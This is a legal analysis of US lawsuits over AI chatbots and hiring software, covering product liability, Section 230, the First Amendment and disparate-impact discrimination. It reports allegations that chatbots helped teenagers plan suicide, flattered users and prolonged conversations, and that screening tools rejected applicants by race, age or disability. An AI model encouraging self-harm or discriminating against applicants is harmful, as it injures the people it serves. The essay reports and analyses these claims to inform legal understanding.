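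The company argued that its app was a service. Florida's strict liability law does not define a product, so Conway looked at how other courts had treated software. Rulings such as *James v. Meow Media* (2002) supported the company. In that case, brought after a teenager shot his classmates, the Sixth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in video games and films as products. But a Florida trial court had ruled that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by a plaintiff who was hit by a driver and blamed the app for distracting the driver. That claim was about how the app worked, not about any ideas it conveyed.

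Conway found both kinds of complaint in Garcia's suit. Garcia objected to content, namely what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that Character A.I. is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She wrote that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

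Conway's distinction between design and content works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what its characters say. It works less well for the characters' human mannerisms, because users encounter them only in the text. Her reason for connecting the design to the harm is also too broad. Everything a model writes results from choices about its design and training, so by that reasoning all content would count as design.

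Under a narrower version, the plaintiff would have to describe the safer design without listing ideas the model may not express. A break after two hours of chatting or a parental alert would pass this test. Training a model to agree with users less often would probably pass too, since it changes a general tendency and leaves every subject open. A demand that the model never discuss suicide would fail.

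The defendants also argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Conway agreed that they did not have the kind of custody over Sewell that a hospital has over a patient. But Florida recognises a duty whenever someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and she found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that standard. The First Amendment protects speech, but Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the characters' output was speech.

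Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as applying the reasoning of the social media litigation to a generative chatbot. That describes the method fairly, but the ruling has limited weight because Conway was deciding motions to dismiss and the parties settled before an appeals court could review her reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Character A.I. is also narrower than ChatGPT. Most people open it to talk to a character, so it is easier to say what the company designed it for.

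### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had started using for schoolwork, helped him plan his suicide. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* has separate counts for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If a judge rules that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence counts can still proceed.

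OpenAI answered that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said the chatbot had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reports.

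The referrals weaken the claim that OpenAI failed to warn, but they could help either side on the design claim. A jury may conclude that the system did what a careful person would do, or that it detected the danger a hundred times and still continued the conversation.

Similar suits have multiplied, but the known rulings of 2026 do not decide whether ChatGPT is a product:

- On 3 February Judge Stephen Murphy joined *Raine* with eleven other suits in San Francisco. His order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also stopped OpenAI from challenging the complaints until a new judge took charge of the group.
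- On 13 April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had pointed to parallel cases in state court, but Seeborg ruled that they would not resolve every claim, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains.
- Later in April another San Francisco judge told OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and to give the woman suing it his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

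Joining the California suits makes it more likely that one judge will answer the product question for all of them. The plaintiffs in seven of the suits asked for this, telling the court that there was "a paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots and that separate judges might contradict each other. Raine's father opposed the move. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), more suits are likely to join the group, including four that the Tech Justice Law Project filed in October.

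Some plaintiffs avoid the product question. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly for telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when, they allege, it was not. To win that claim, they must prove that OpenAI misled people, whether or not ChatGPT is legally a product.

Google also faces this question in a suit by a father whose son died by suicide after using its Gemini chatbot. In May, it argued that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). The argument has some merit, because a jury cannot inspect every reply Gemini might give the way it could inspect a lathe. But it is weaker against complaints about features that stay the same whatever the model writes, such as the lack of an age check.

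### What do ordinary users expect of a general model?

If a judge treats a chatbot as a product, a jury still has to decide whether it is defective. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota, notes that the Raines rely partly on the consumer-expectations test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited that test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Drivers know, for example, that a car should not explode at a stop light, but few know how its floor should crumple in an angled collision.

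The defence will say that a general-purpose model is more like the crumpling floor. People use it to fix code, practise Spanish or talk about a divorce, and no single expectation covers all of these uses. The answers also vary, and developers warn that some will be wrong. If a judge accepts this argument, the consumer-expectations test does not apply and the outcome depends on weighing risk against utility.

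The plaintiffs can reply that a minimum expectation applies whatever the task. Someone who opens ChatGPT for help with geometry does not expect it to help plan a suicide two months later, and a juror can see that without expert testimony. This reply is persuasive for extreme outcomes but much weaker when the complaint is that a chatbot was too agreeable, or gave medical advice that a good doctor would have qualified.

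Where someone encounters the model can also narrow the expectation. A suit filed in November 2026 concerns a 13-year-old called Emma, who used Gemini through Google's search page on a school laptop. Her lawyers write in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that the chatbot "just showed up in Google search one day", and they allege that it went on to help her plan her suicide. A jury could reasonably ask what a parent expects of a search page on a school laptop, which is a far more specific question than what people expect of Gemini.

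Advertising matters for the same reason. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* used Tesla's publicity to explain why a driver would trust Autopilot. Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot can likewise use the developer's safety promises, including those the attorneys general now call deceptive.

### Is there a safer design that leaves the other tasks alone?

Under *Barker*, a jury weighing risks against benefits considers how likely and how serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would cost, and how it would harm the product and its users. For a workshop machine, that harm is usually small, because a better clamp on its lathe does not make its drill worse. But some changes to a language model affect everything it does, so B in Hand's formula has to include the harm to people who were never at risk.

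If 15 of every 10,000 conversations involve a user at risk of suicide, a developer's detector that catches 14 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 114 conversations. In about 100 of those, the user is in no danger. If the model ends every flagged conversation for the sake of the 14, it also shuts out nurses, novelists and grieving relatives. If it only displays a helpline number, the false alarms do almost no harm, but the number may also do less for the people in danger.

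So the plaintiffs' case depends heavily on which alternative design they propose. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco suits object to ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, human mannerisms, flattery, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. A company can switch off memory for teenagers without affecting other users, but reducing flattery means retraining the model, which could change how it edits an essay or reviews a business plan. Many users would call that an improvement, but OpenAI could ask the plaintiffs to show that flattery can be reduced without making the model worse at other things. In California, OpenAI would have to show that this isn't possible.

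Defence lawyers expect the requirement of a feasible alternative design to be one of their better arguments. A summary of Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) lists it, along with injury and causation, among the traditional requirements that still limit product liability suits over generative AI.

A company's own updates may help a plaintiff show that a safer design was possible. After the Raines sued, OpenAI added controls that let parents limit how their teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if a teenager seems to be in distress. Courts often exclude evidence of later repairs so that companies are not afraid to make them, but California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this exclusion does not apply to strict liability. Since developers replace their models several times a year, plaintiffs will usually have a later version to compare. They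 still have to show that the safer version was feasible when the harm occurred.

### Is misuse foreseeable when a model can do almost anything?

A maker has to allow for misuse that it could foresee, though it is not normally liable for a use that nobody could have predicted. Georgia's Supreme Court applied this rule to Snapchat's speed filter in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), after a driver who was allegedly using the filter at over 100 miles an hour hit another car. The court held that Snap could owe a duty to design against that risk even though the driver was breaking the law.

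Whether a chatbot's developer could foresee a misuse, and so owes a duty, depends on how specifically a judge describes that misuse. OpenAI knows that some of its hundreds of millions of users will mention suicide, but it cannot foresee what a particular user will do on a particular night. In *Garcia*, Conway used the general description and asked only whether releasing the app created a foreseeable risk to the public. Under that approach, the developer of a general model will often owe a duty, because it can foresee nearly every common kind of misuse.

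OpenAI prefers the specific description in a suit over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow who is suing alleges that his long conversations with ChatGPT would have alerted any reasonable person, according to a summary of her complaint in Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The summary's publication also lists seven suits over a school shooting in British Columbia, in which families allege that OpenAI's employees had warned that the user was a threat.

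If the families in the British Columbia suits can prove that, they do not need the general description. OpenAI would have known about a particular dangerous person, which the maker of a lathe or a phone filter seldom does. That would strengthen a negligence claim more than a design-defect claim, because it concerns what people at the company did after learning of the danger.

Even if a company could foresee a harm, plaintiffs must also show that its product caused it. Courts long treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, and a shooter's decision to kill is an even clearer break. The plaintiffs can answer that an act does not break the chain if the risk of that act is what made the design dangerous. A jury could also divide the fault, as the Miami jury did between McGee and Tesla, though assigning a percentage to a dead child would be much harder than assigning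 one to a careless driver.

### Who is responsible when another company builds on the model?

Under tort law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a finished product and doing so made the product defective. Otherwise the maker of the finished product is responsible. In 1996, for example, the Eighth Circuit held that DuPont was not liable for supplying the Teflon in jaw implants, because Teflon was safe for many purposes and another company had decided to use it in the implants.

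A developer whose model is used in somebody else's companion app will want to argue that its position is like DuPont's, because the deployer chose the app's purpose, wrote the instructions that give the character its personality, and decided whether to check users' ages. This defence is strong if the deployer removed safeguards or ignored the developer's conditions. It is weaker if the fault was already in the model. If a model flatters users because its developer trained it that way, every app built on it may have the same flaw, as if DuPont had supplied Teflon that crumbled in every use.

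*Garcia* gives some support for suing the developer as well as the deployer. Google argued that it neither made nor distributed Character A.I., but Conway let the claim against it as a component supplier go forward. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats this issue as one of three main questions and concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Google's position was unusual, however. Garcia alleged that Character A.I.'s founders first built the underlying model while working at Google, and Google later supplied computing power and paid for a licence in a $2.7 billion deal. A developer that only sells access to its model over the internet has a better argument that it took no part in the finished product.

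Users customise these products too. Anyone on Character A.I. can create a character by typing a name and a description. A company could argue that the user designed the harmful character, but Garcia alleged that such characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. If that is right, a user who types a description is closer to adjusting the product than designing it.

An injured person may get paid only if the supplier is liable. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Plaintiffs who can sue only the company that ran an app may win a judgment that the company can't pay, so they have a strong reason to argue that the defect was in the model.

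## Do rulings on recommendation feeds protect the makers of chatbots?

If a court rules that a chatbot is a product, the company that makes it still has two possible defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for information that other people provide. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to limit speech, and since 1964 the Supreme Court has applied it to damages in private lawsuits. Social media companies have used both to defend the algorithms that choose posts and videos for their users.

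Chatbot developers will find it harder to use Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses at the same time. Section 230 shields a company from liability for other people's words, while the First Amendment most obviously protects the company's own. A developer that claims a chatbot's reply as its own speech gives the plaintiff an argument that Section 230 does not apply.

### Section 230 and other people's posts

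Under Section 230, courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A service that helps write an unlawful post can therefore lose protection for that post. The law exempts intellectual property claims, so it doesn't protect developers in the copyright suits.

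The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit applied this test to Roommates.com, a website for finding flatmates. The site was not liable for what users typed into an open text box, even if it was discriminatory. The court called features like this "neutral tools". But the site could be liable for a search system it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

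In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had suggested Hamas content to users. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook because the algorithms matched posts to users by objective factors that applied to any content. The court reasoned that arranging and displaying other people's posts did not make Facebook the creator of those posts. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result the same year in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*.

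These rulings depend on a user having written the harmful post. When ChatGPT answers a question, no user has posted the answer, so a developer can cite *Force v. Facebook* only as an analogy.

### What Gonzalez left undecided

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court left open how Section 230 applies to algorithms. Islamic State gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case decided the same day, the Court held that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack by running algorithms that treated the group's content like any other. The Gonzalez family's complaint seemed to fail for the same reason, so the justices declined to address Section 230, as Courthouse News reported. *Force* and *Dyroff* therefore remained binding in their circuits.

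Lawyers still quote a remark by Justice Neil Gorsuch at the hearing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, he pointed out that Section 230 lists "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" among the things a protected service may do. He thought search engines typically do no more than this. But he said that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today", and suggested that such content goes beyond the list and is not protected.

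The remark has no force as precedent. Gorsuch was testing a lawyer's argument, and he introduced the next step with "let's assume that's right". Malcolm Stewart, who argued for the federal government, disputed his reading of the list, replying that it only helps to define which services qualify for the shield. A service on the list still gets protection only for information that comes from others. This disagreement could matter for AI search summaries, because "digesting content" fairly describes what they do.

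Justice Elena Kagan doubted that the Court should change the limits of platforms' legal protection. She said the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet" and asked whether Congress should do it.

### When a feed is the company's own speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered First Amendment challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it curates a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. However, the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, therefore called the discussion of feeds nonbinding dicta.

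The majority also left open whether a feed is expressive if its algorithm responds only to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, said in a concurrence that she thought the First Amendment protects people's choice to remove posts on some subject, even when they write an algorithm to find the posts and software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about owners who hand "the reins to an AI tool" and ask it simply to remove hateful posts, since the tool would then decide what counts as hateful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* counts Barrett among four justices who raised this doubt.

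Eight weeks after *Moody*, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia used it against a platform. In the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024), TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, who died trying to copy it. The court reasoned as follows:

1. Section 230 protects a service only from claims over information that somebody else provided.
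2. Under *Moody*, a platform that curates other people's posts produces expression of its own.
3. TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 did not bar a claim based on it.

The Third Circuit acknowledged that other circuits had seen recommendations differently. It also limited its conclusion, noting that TikTok had conceded that its algorithm was like those in *Moody* and that the video had reached Nylah without any specific request from her. The court wrote that if she had found the video by searching, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos.

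The second step is the doubtful one, because *Moody* concerned the Constitution and Congress may use a different idea of authorship in a statute. Gorsuch had made this point at the *Gonzalez* hearing, saying that choosing what to show might count as speech under the First Amendment and still leave somebody else as the provider under Section 230. The law professor Goldman attacks the decision for its effect on the statute in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees that Section 230 should not block claims about TikTok's own design, but thinks the court should have reached that conclusion without *Moody*.

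*Anderson* also gives platforms an odd incentive not to enforce their own standards through their feeds. Under its logic, a feed that enforces the company's standards is the company's speech and loses Section 230 protection, while a feed that only follows users' clicks may keep it.

### A feed, a search summary and a chatbot reply

Suppose a web page falsely reports that a dentist has lost her licence. If she sues the technology company that spread the story, her chances of winning depend on what the company's system did with the page.

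If a social media feed showed the story to users, the company is protected in New York under *Force*, but might not be in Philadelphia under *Anderson*. A search engine that displayed the false sentence as an extract has a strong defence almost anywhere. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a Google search extract wrongly seemed to link a man to a child-indecency case. The Sixth Circuit applied Section 230 because Google had only trimmed and reformatted text that others had written.

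AI search summaries are a harder case. If a summary rewords a false report about a dentist, the company can argue that the page's author provided the falsehood and that the rewording added nothing unlawful. If the summary confuses the dentist with another dentist of the same name, no page contains the false statement and the company's system created it. A plaintiff sued Microsoft over this kind of error in 2023, after Bing's AI summary mixed facts about him with facts about a man who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy.

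A chatbot can do any of these things, and its user can also supply the falsehood. A patient who tells ChatGPT to write a review saying that the dentist lost her licence is the obvious source of the lie, unlike a patient who asks a neutral question and gets the same story because ChatGPT invented it. Some of a general-purpose model's replies can therefore have a plausible Section 230 defence while others have none, so a ruling that the law does or does not cover "ChatGPT" would be too broad.

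| Output | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Feed of users' posts | Protected under *Force*; not under *Anderson* if the platform's own curation pushed the post | Protected under *Moody* if the feed reflects the platform's standards; open if it only tracks behaviour |
| Search summary | Strong for extracts, arguable for faithful restatements, weak for new errors | Some support from rulings on search results, but not settled for generated text |
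| Chatbot reply | Weak, unless the user or a quoted source supplied the harmful part | Not settled |

Those who think Section 230 protects chatbot makers reply that a model only rearranges what others wrote. The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that ChatGPT is "entirely driven by third-party input", because it needs a prompt and learned from public text. Two federal trial courts had accepted a similar argument about autocomplete, where a search engine suggests the rest of a query. They reasoned that a suggestion shows only that other people have connected a name with certain terms.

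But a chatbot's reply usually asserts something, which a suggested search term does not. The statute's words "in whole or in part" are a bigger obstacle to protection, because a developer who contributed even partly to the harmful content loses it. Even if the user and millions of web authors contributed to a reply, the developer who trained the model to write it probably did too. The plaintiff's case is strongest in suits like *Raine*, which allege that the chatbot encouraged a user, because nobody else provided that encouragement.

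Neither *Force* nor *Anderson* binds a judge in a chatbot suit. *Force* depended on users' posts, and the court in *Anderson* relied on the fact that nobody had asked for the video, whereas a chatbot's user always types something. But *Anderson* is the more damaging analogy for developers, because if choosing another person's video can be a company's own speech, writing a new paragraph is more clearly so.

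### Has any court applied Section 230 to generated text?

Apparently not yet. In August 2026 the law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the question as "an issue of first impression". The nearest rulings come from federal trial judges in northern California, and they concern AI that works on users' content:

- In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a judge held that a platform keeps Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate posts.
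- In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), judges let claims over advertisements continue because Meta's own tools might have helped to create the unlawful content. Whether they had contributed enough was a question of fact.

Of the two situations, *Bouck* is closer to a chatbot case because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative tools had shaped the ads. But the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse the decision.

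Developers have partly avoided the question. Character Technologies did not raise a Section 230 defence in *Garcia*, which a policy researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) took as a sign that companies doubt it would work. Other suits have ended on different grounds. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of financial misconduct. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist had not believed the story.

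A Ninth Circuit decision of 10 August 2026 may delay an answer further. According to *Section 230 stories* (Masnick and Beadon, 2026), the court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. If the decision stands, a developer that loses an early motion on Section 230 generally won't be able to appeal immediately. Masnick objects that the law's main value was that it ended weak suits early.

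### What the Garcia court said about speech

*Garcia*, the suit over a teenager's suicide in which Judge Conway treated parts of a chatbot app as a product, also produced the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's words are speech. All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to Eric Goldman's blog, they relied on users' right to receive the characters' messages rather than the company's right to publish them. This avoided the tension with Section 230, because a company can defend its users' right to hear something without calling it the company's speech.

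Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but that right applies only if the chatbot's output is speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (LLM stands for large language model). They had compared Character A.I. to books, films and video games, but she thought they had addressed only whether it resembled those media, and not the important question of how it resembled them. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to Courthouse News.

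Conway did not decide that chatbot output is not speech, although some reports said she had. The Free Speech Center at MTSU notes that she limited her statement to "this stage", and the defendants could have tried again, with evidence about how the model works, until the settlement.

Critics thought the judge should have ruled more in the defence's favour. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that the ruling breaks with a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was wrong.

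No later court is known to have adopted or rejected Conway's view in a decision on a chatbot. In July 2026, Judge Adams in Delaware considered the activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Google's AI defamed him, but left the novel questions open at the motion-to-dismiss stage, Claims Journal (2026) reports. The next ruling could come in the Florida State University shooting case, where the widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

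### Should the First Amendment protect what a chatbot writes?

The developers' best argument is probably the one from listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office for foreign communist mail before receiving it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion or the Chinese government has a similar interest in an uncensored answer, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

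Garcia's side can reply that people wrote the mail in *Lamont*, and that a right to receive information does not entitle a company to supply it carelessly. The second reply is persuasive for a narrow remedy, such as an age check, but much less so for an order that would stop adults from discussing a subject.

Developers can also argue that making a chatbot resembles publishing. According to AEI, Character Technologies pointed out that courts had often dismissed suits blaming media for a suicide or a killing. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a New York judge held that search results can be speech because engineers write the algorithms and build their judgments into them. Some developers publish detailed rules for how their models should behave, which resemble the platform standards in *Moody*.

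Barrett's concurrence suggests an answer. Engineers may choose a model's general tone without choosing, or even anticipating, a particular reply. Controlling replies more closely strengthens their claim that the replies are their own speech, but weakens their claim that someone else provided the words or that they could not have foreseen them.

Opponents of protection argue that a chatbot's reply has no human speaker. According to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, Garcia's lawyers cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a case brought by plaintiffs who earned money from a cat they had trained to talk. The Eleventh Circuit remarked in 1983 that the cat was not a person with free-speech rights. The comparison counters the claim that a model has rights of its own, but developers are likely to assert their own rights or those of their users, which the comparison does not address.

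Plaintiffs have a stronger argument when they sue over a chatbot's design. A missing parental alert or age check expresses nothing, so a court can award damages for it without deciding whether the chatbot's replies are speech. *Lemmon*, the Snapchat speed-filter case, also supports this approach under Section 230. The defence can answer that plaintiffs sometimes relabel content as design, and Conway's product ruling raises the same difficulty.

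Even if judges decide that chatbot output is speech, plaintiffs can still win some claims, because the First Amendment has never fully protected defamation or incitement. But these claims often depend on what the speaker knew or intended. For incitement, the speaker must intend to cause imminent lawless action. A model has no state of mind that a court knows how to assess, so judges will have to ask what the company's employees knew. Employees will usually have known nothing about one reply among billions, unless someone had already warned them about that user or that kind of reply.

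## Do rulings on hiring and tenant-screening software reach a general-purpose model used for the same task?

Job applicants and tenants usually sue over a score or a rejection, so who chose the criteria matters more than whether the software is generative. The seller of a scoring program decides how it judges applicants, but an employer who uses a chatbot may type in its own criteria.

### How disparate impact works

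American law forbids two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a practice on a protected group, and the plaintiff does not have to prove intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well. In 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. A claim has three steps:

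1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significantly unequal effect.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Housing suits follow similar steps. Age claims are easier to defend against, because an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and there is no third step.

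Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through the same screening program, and 400 men and 280 women pass. The women's pass rate is 28% and the men's is 40%, a ratio of 0.70. Under a federal guideline from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is usually evidence of an unequal effect. Courts also ask whether the gap could be chance, which experts measure in standard deviations:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

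Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, p is the overall pass rate (34%), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. The result is 0.12 ÷ √(0.34 × 0.66 × 0.002), or about 5.7 standard deviations. Courts usually look for at least two, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

If the same applicants were divided evenly among ten employers, each would have 100 men and 100 women, of whom 40 and 28 would pass. The ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be only about 1.8 standard deviations, below the usual threshold of two. Each employer would need about 125 applicants of each sex to reach that threshold. A woman who sues one employer may therefore lose, even though the combined results from all ten would easily succeed as evidence against the company that supplied the software.

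Adding employers together can also create a gap that none of them caused:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A, which passes half of all applicants | 300 of 600 | 60 of 120 |
| Employer B, which passes a quarter | 100 of 400 | 220 of 880 |
| Both together | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

Both employers treat men and women identically, but more women applied to the one that is harder to get into. An expert can avoid this error by comparing men and women within each employer before combining the results, but this requires records of who applied where.

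### The cases so far

| Case | Complaint | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (New York) | A tutoring company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over | The company paid $365,000 | Settlement, 2023 |
| *Huskey v. State Farm* (Illinois) | An insurer's fraud-detection software subjected Black homeowners' claims to more checks and delay | A disparate-impact claim against the insurer continued | Motion to dismiss, 2023 |
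| *Louis v. SafeRent* (Massachusetts) | A tenant-scoring program relied on credit history and ignored the value of housing vouchers, which hurt Black and Hispanic tenants | The claim against the vendor continued, and it later settled for about $2.3 million | Motion to dismiss, 2023; settlement, 2024 |
| *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* | A criminal-records screening program led landlords to reject Hispanic and Black tenants | The vendor won | Appeal after a trial, 2026 |
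| *Mobley v. Workday* (California) | Hiring software screened out applicants because of race, age and disability | Most claims against the vendor are continuing | Not yet tried |

*iTutorGroup* is the least useful of these cases for general-purpose models. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, accused the company of deliberately writing age limits into its software, so it did not have to prove disparate impact. In *Huskey*, the plaintiffs sued a company that used the software on its own customers. In the other three cases, the plaintiffs sued vendors, and only *CoreLogic* produced a precedent that binds other judges.

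### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday but none of the employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

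In July 2024 Lin let the amended suit continue in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) relies on the wording of the federal statutes, which define an employer to include "any agent" of one. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting. She cited an appellate ruling against a benefits administrator whose tables gave men larger pensions, and thought it would be absurd if the administrator could have escaped liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculation.

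Lin also said that a spreadsheet's maker is not an agent of an employer who uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, and that the email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either, because neither company takes part in the decision. Workday differed because, on Mobley's account, its software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a practice has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

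In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants over 40 join the suit. Workday argued that employers use its features differently and can switch them off. Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the same recommendation system had allegedly scored or ranked all the applicants. One of Workday's tools compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that she also rejected the argument that the effect might vary from employer to employer. The approval required little evidence, and its only effect is that applicants are notified of the suit. Workday can ask her to split up the collective later.

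The ruling of June 2026 may matter more to AI developers, because it concerns California's discrimination law. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin held that the law can cover applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that an agent is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. According to HR Dive, Workday did not dispute that it trains and operates the tools in California. The leading AI developers based in California also train and operate their models there, so this reasoning could apply to them if they count as employers' agents at all.

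Workday says the claims are false and that its tools "do not make hiring decisions", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). No court has yet decided whether its software discriminates. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing complains that commentators read too much into an earlier order in the case, which she sums up as "not much, carry on". The age claim is also vulnerable, because the federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have held that federal age law doesn't give job applicants, as opposed to employees, a disparate-impact claim. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

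### Why the vendor won in CoreLogic

Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury, to move in with her. Her property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CoreLogic's program CrimSAFE, which reported a criminal record. WinnResidential refused him. The record was a shoplifting charge that a Pennsylvania court later withdrew.

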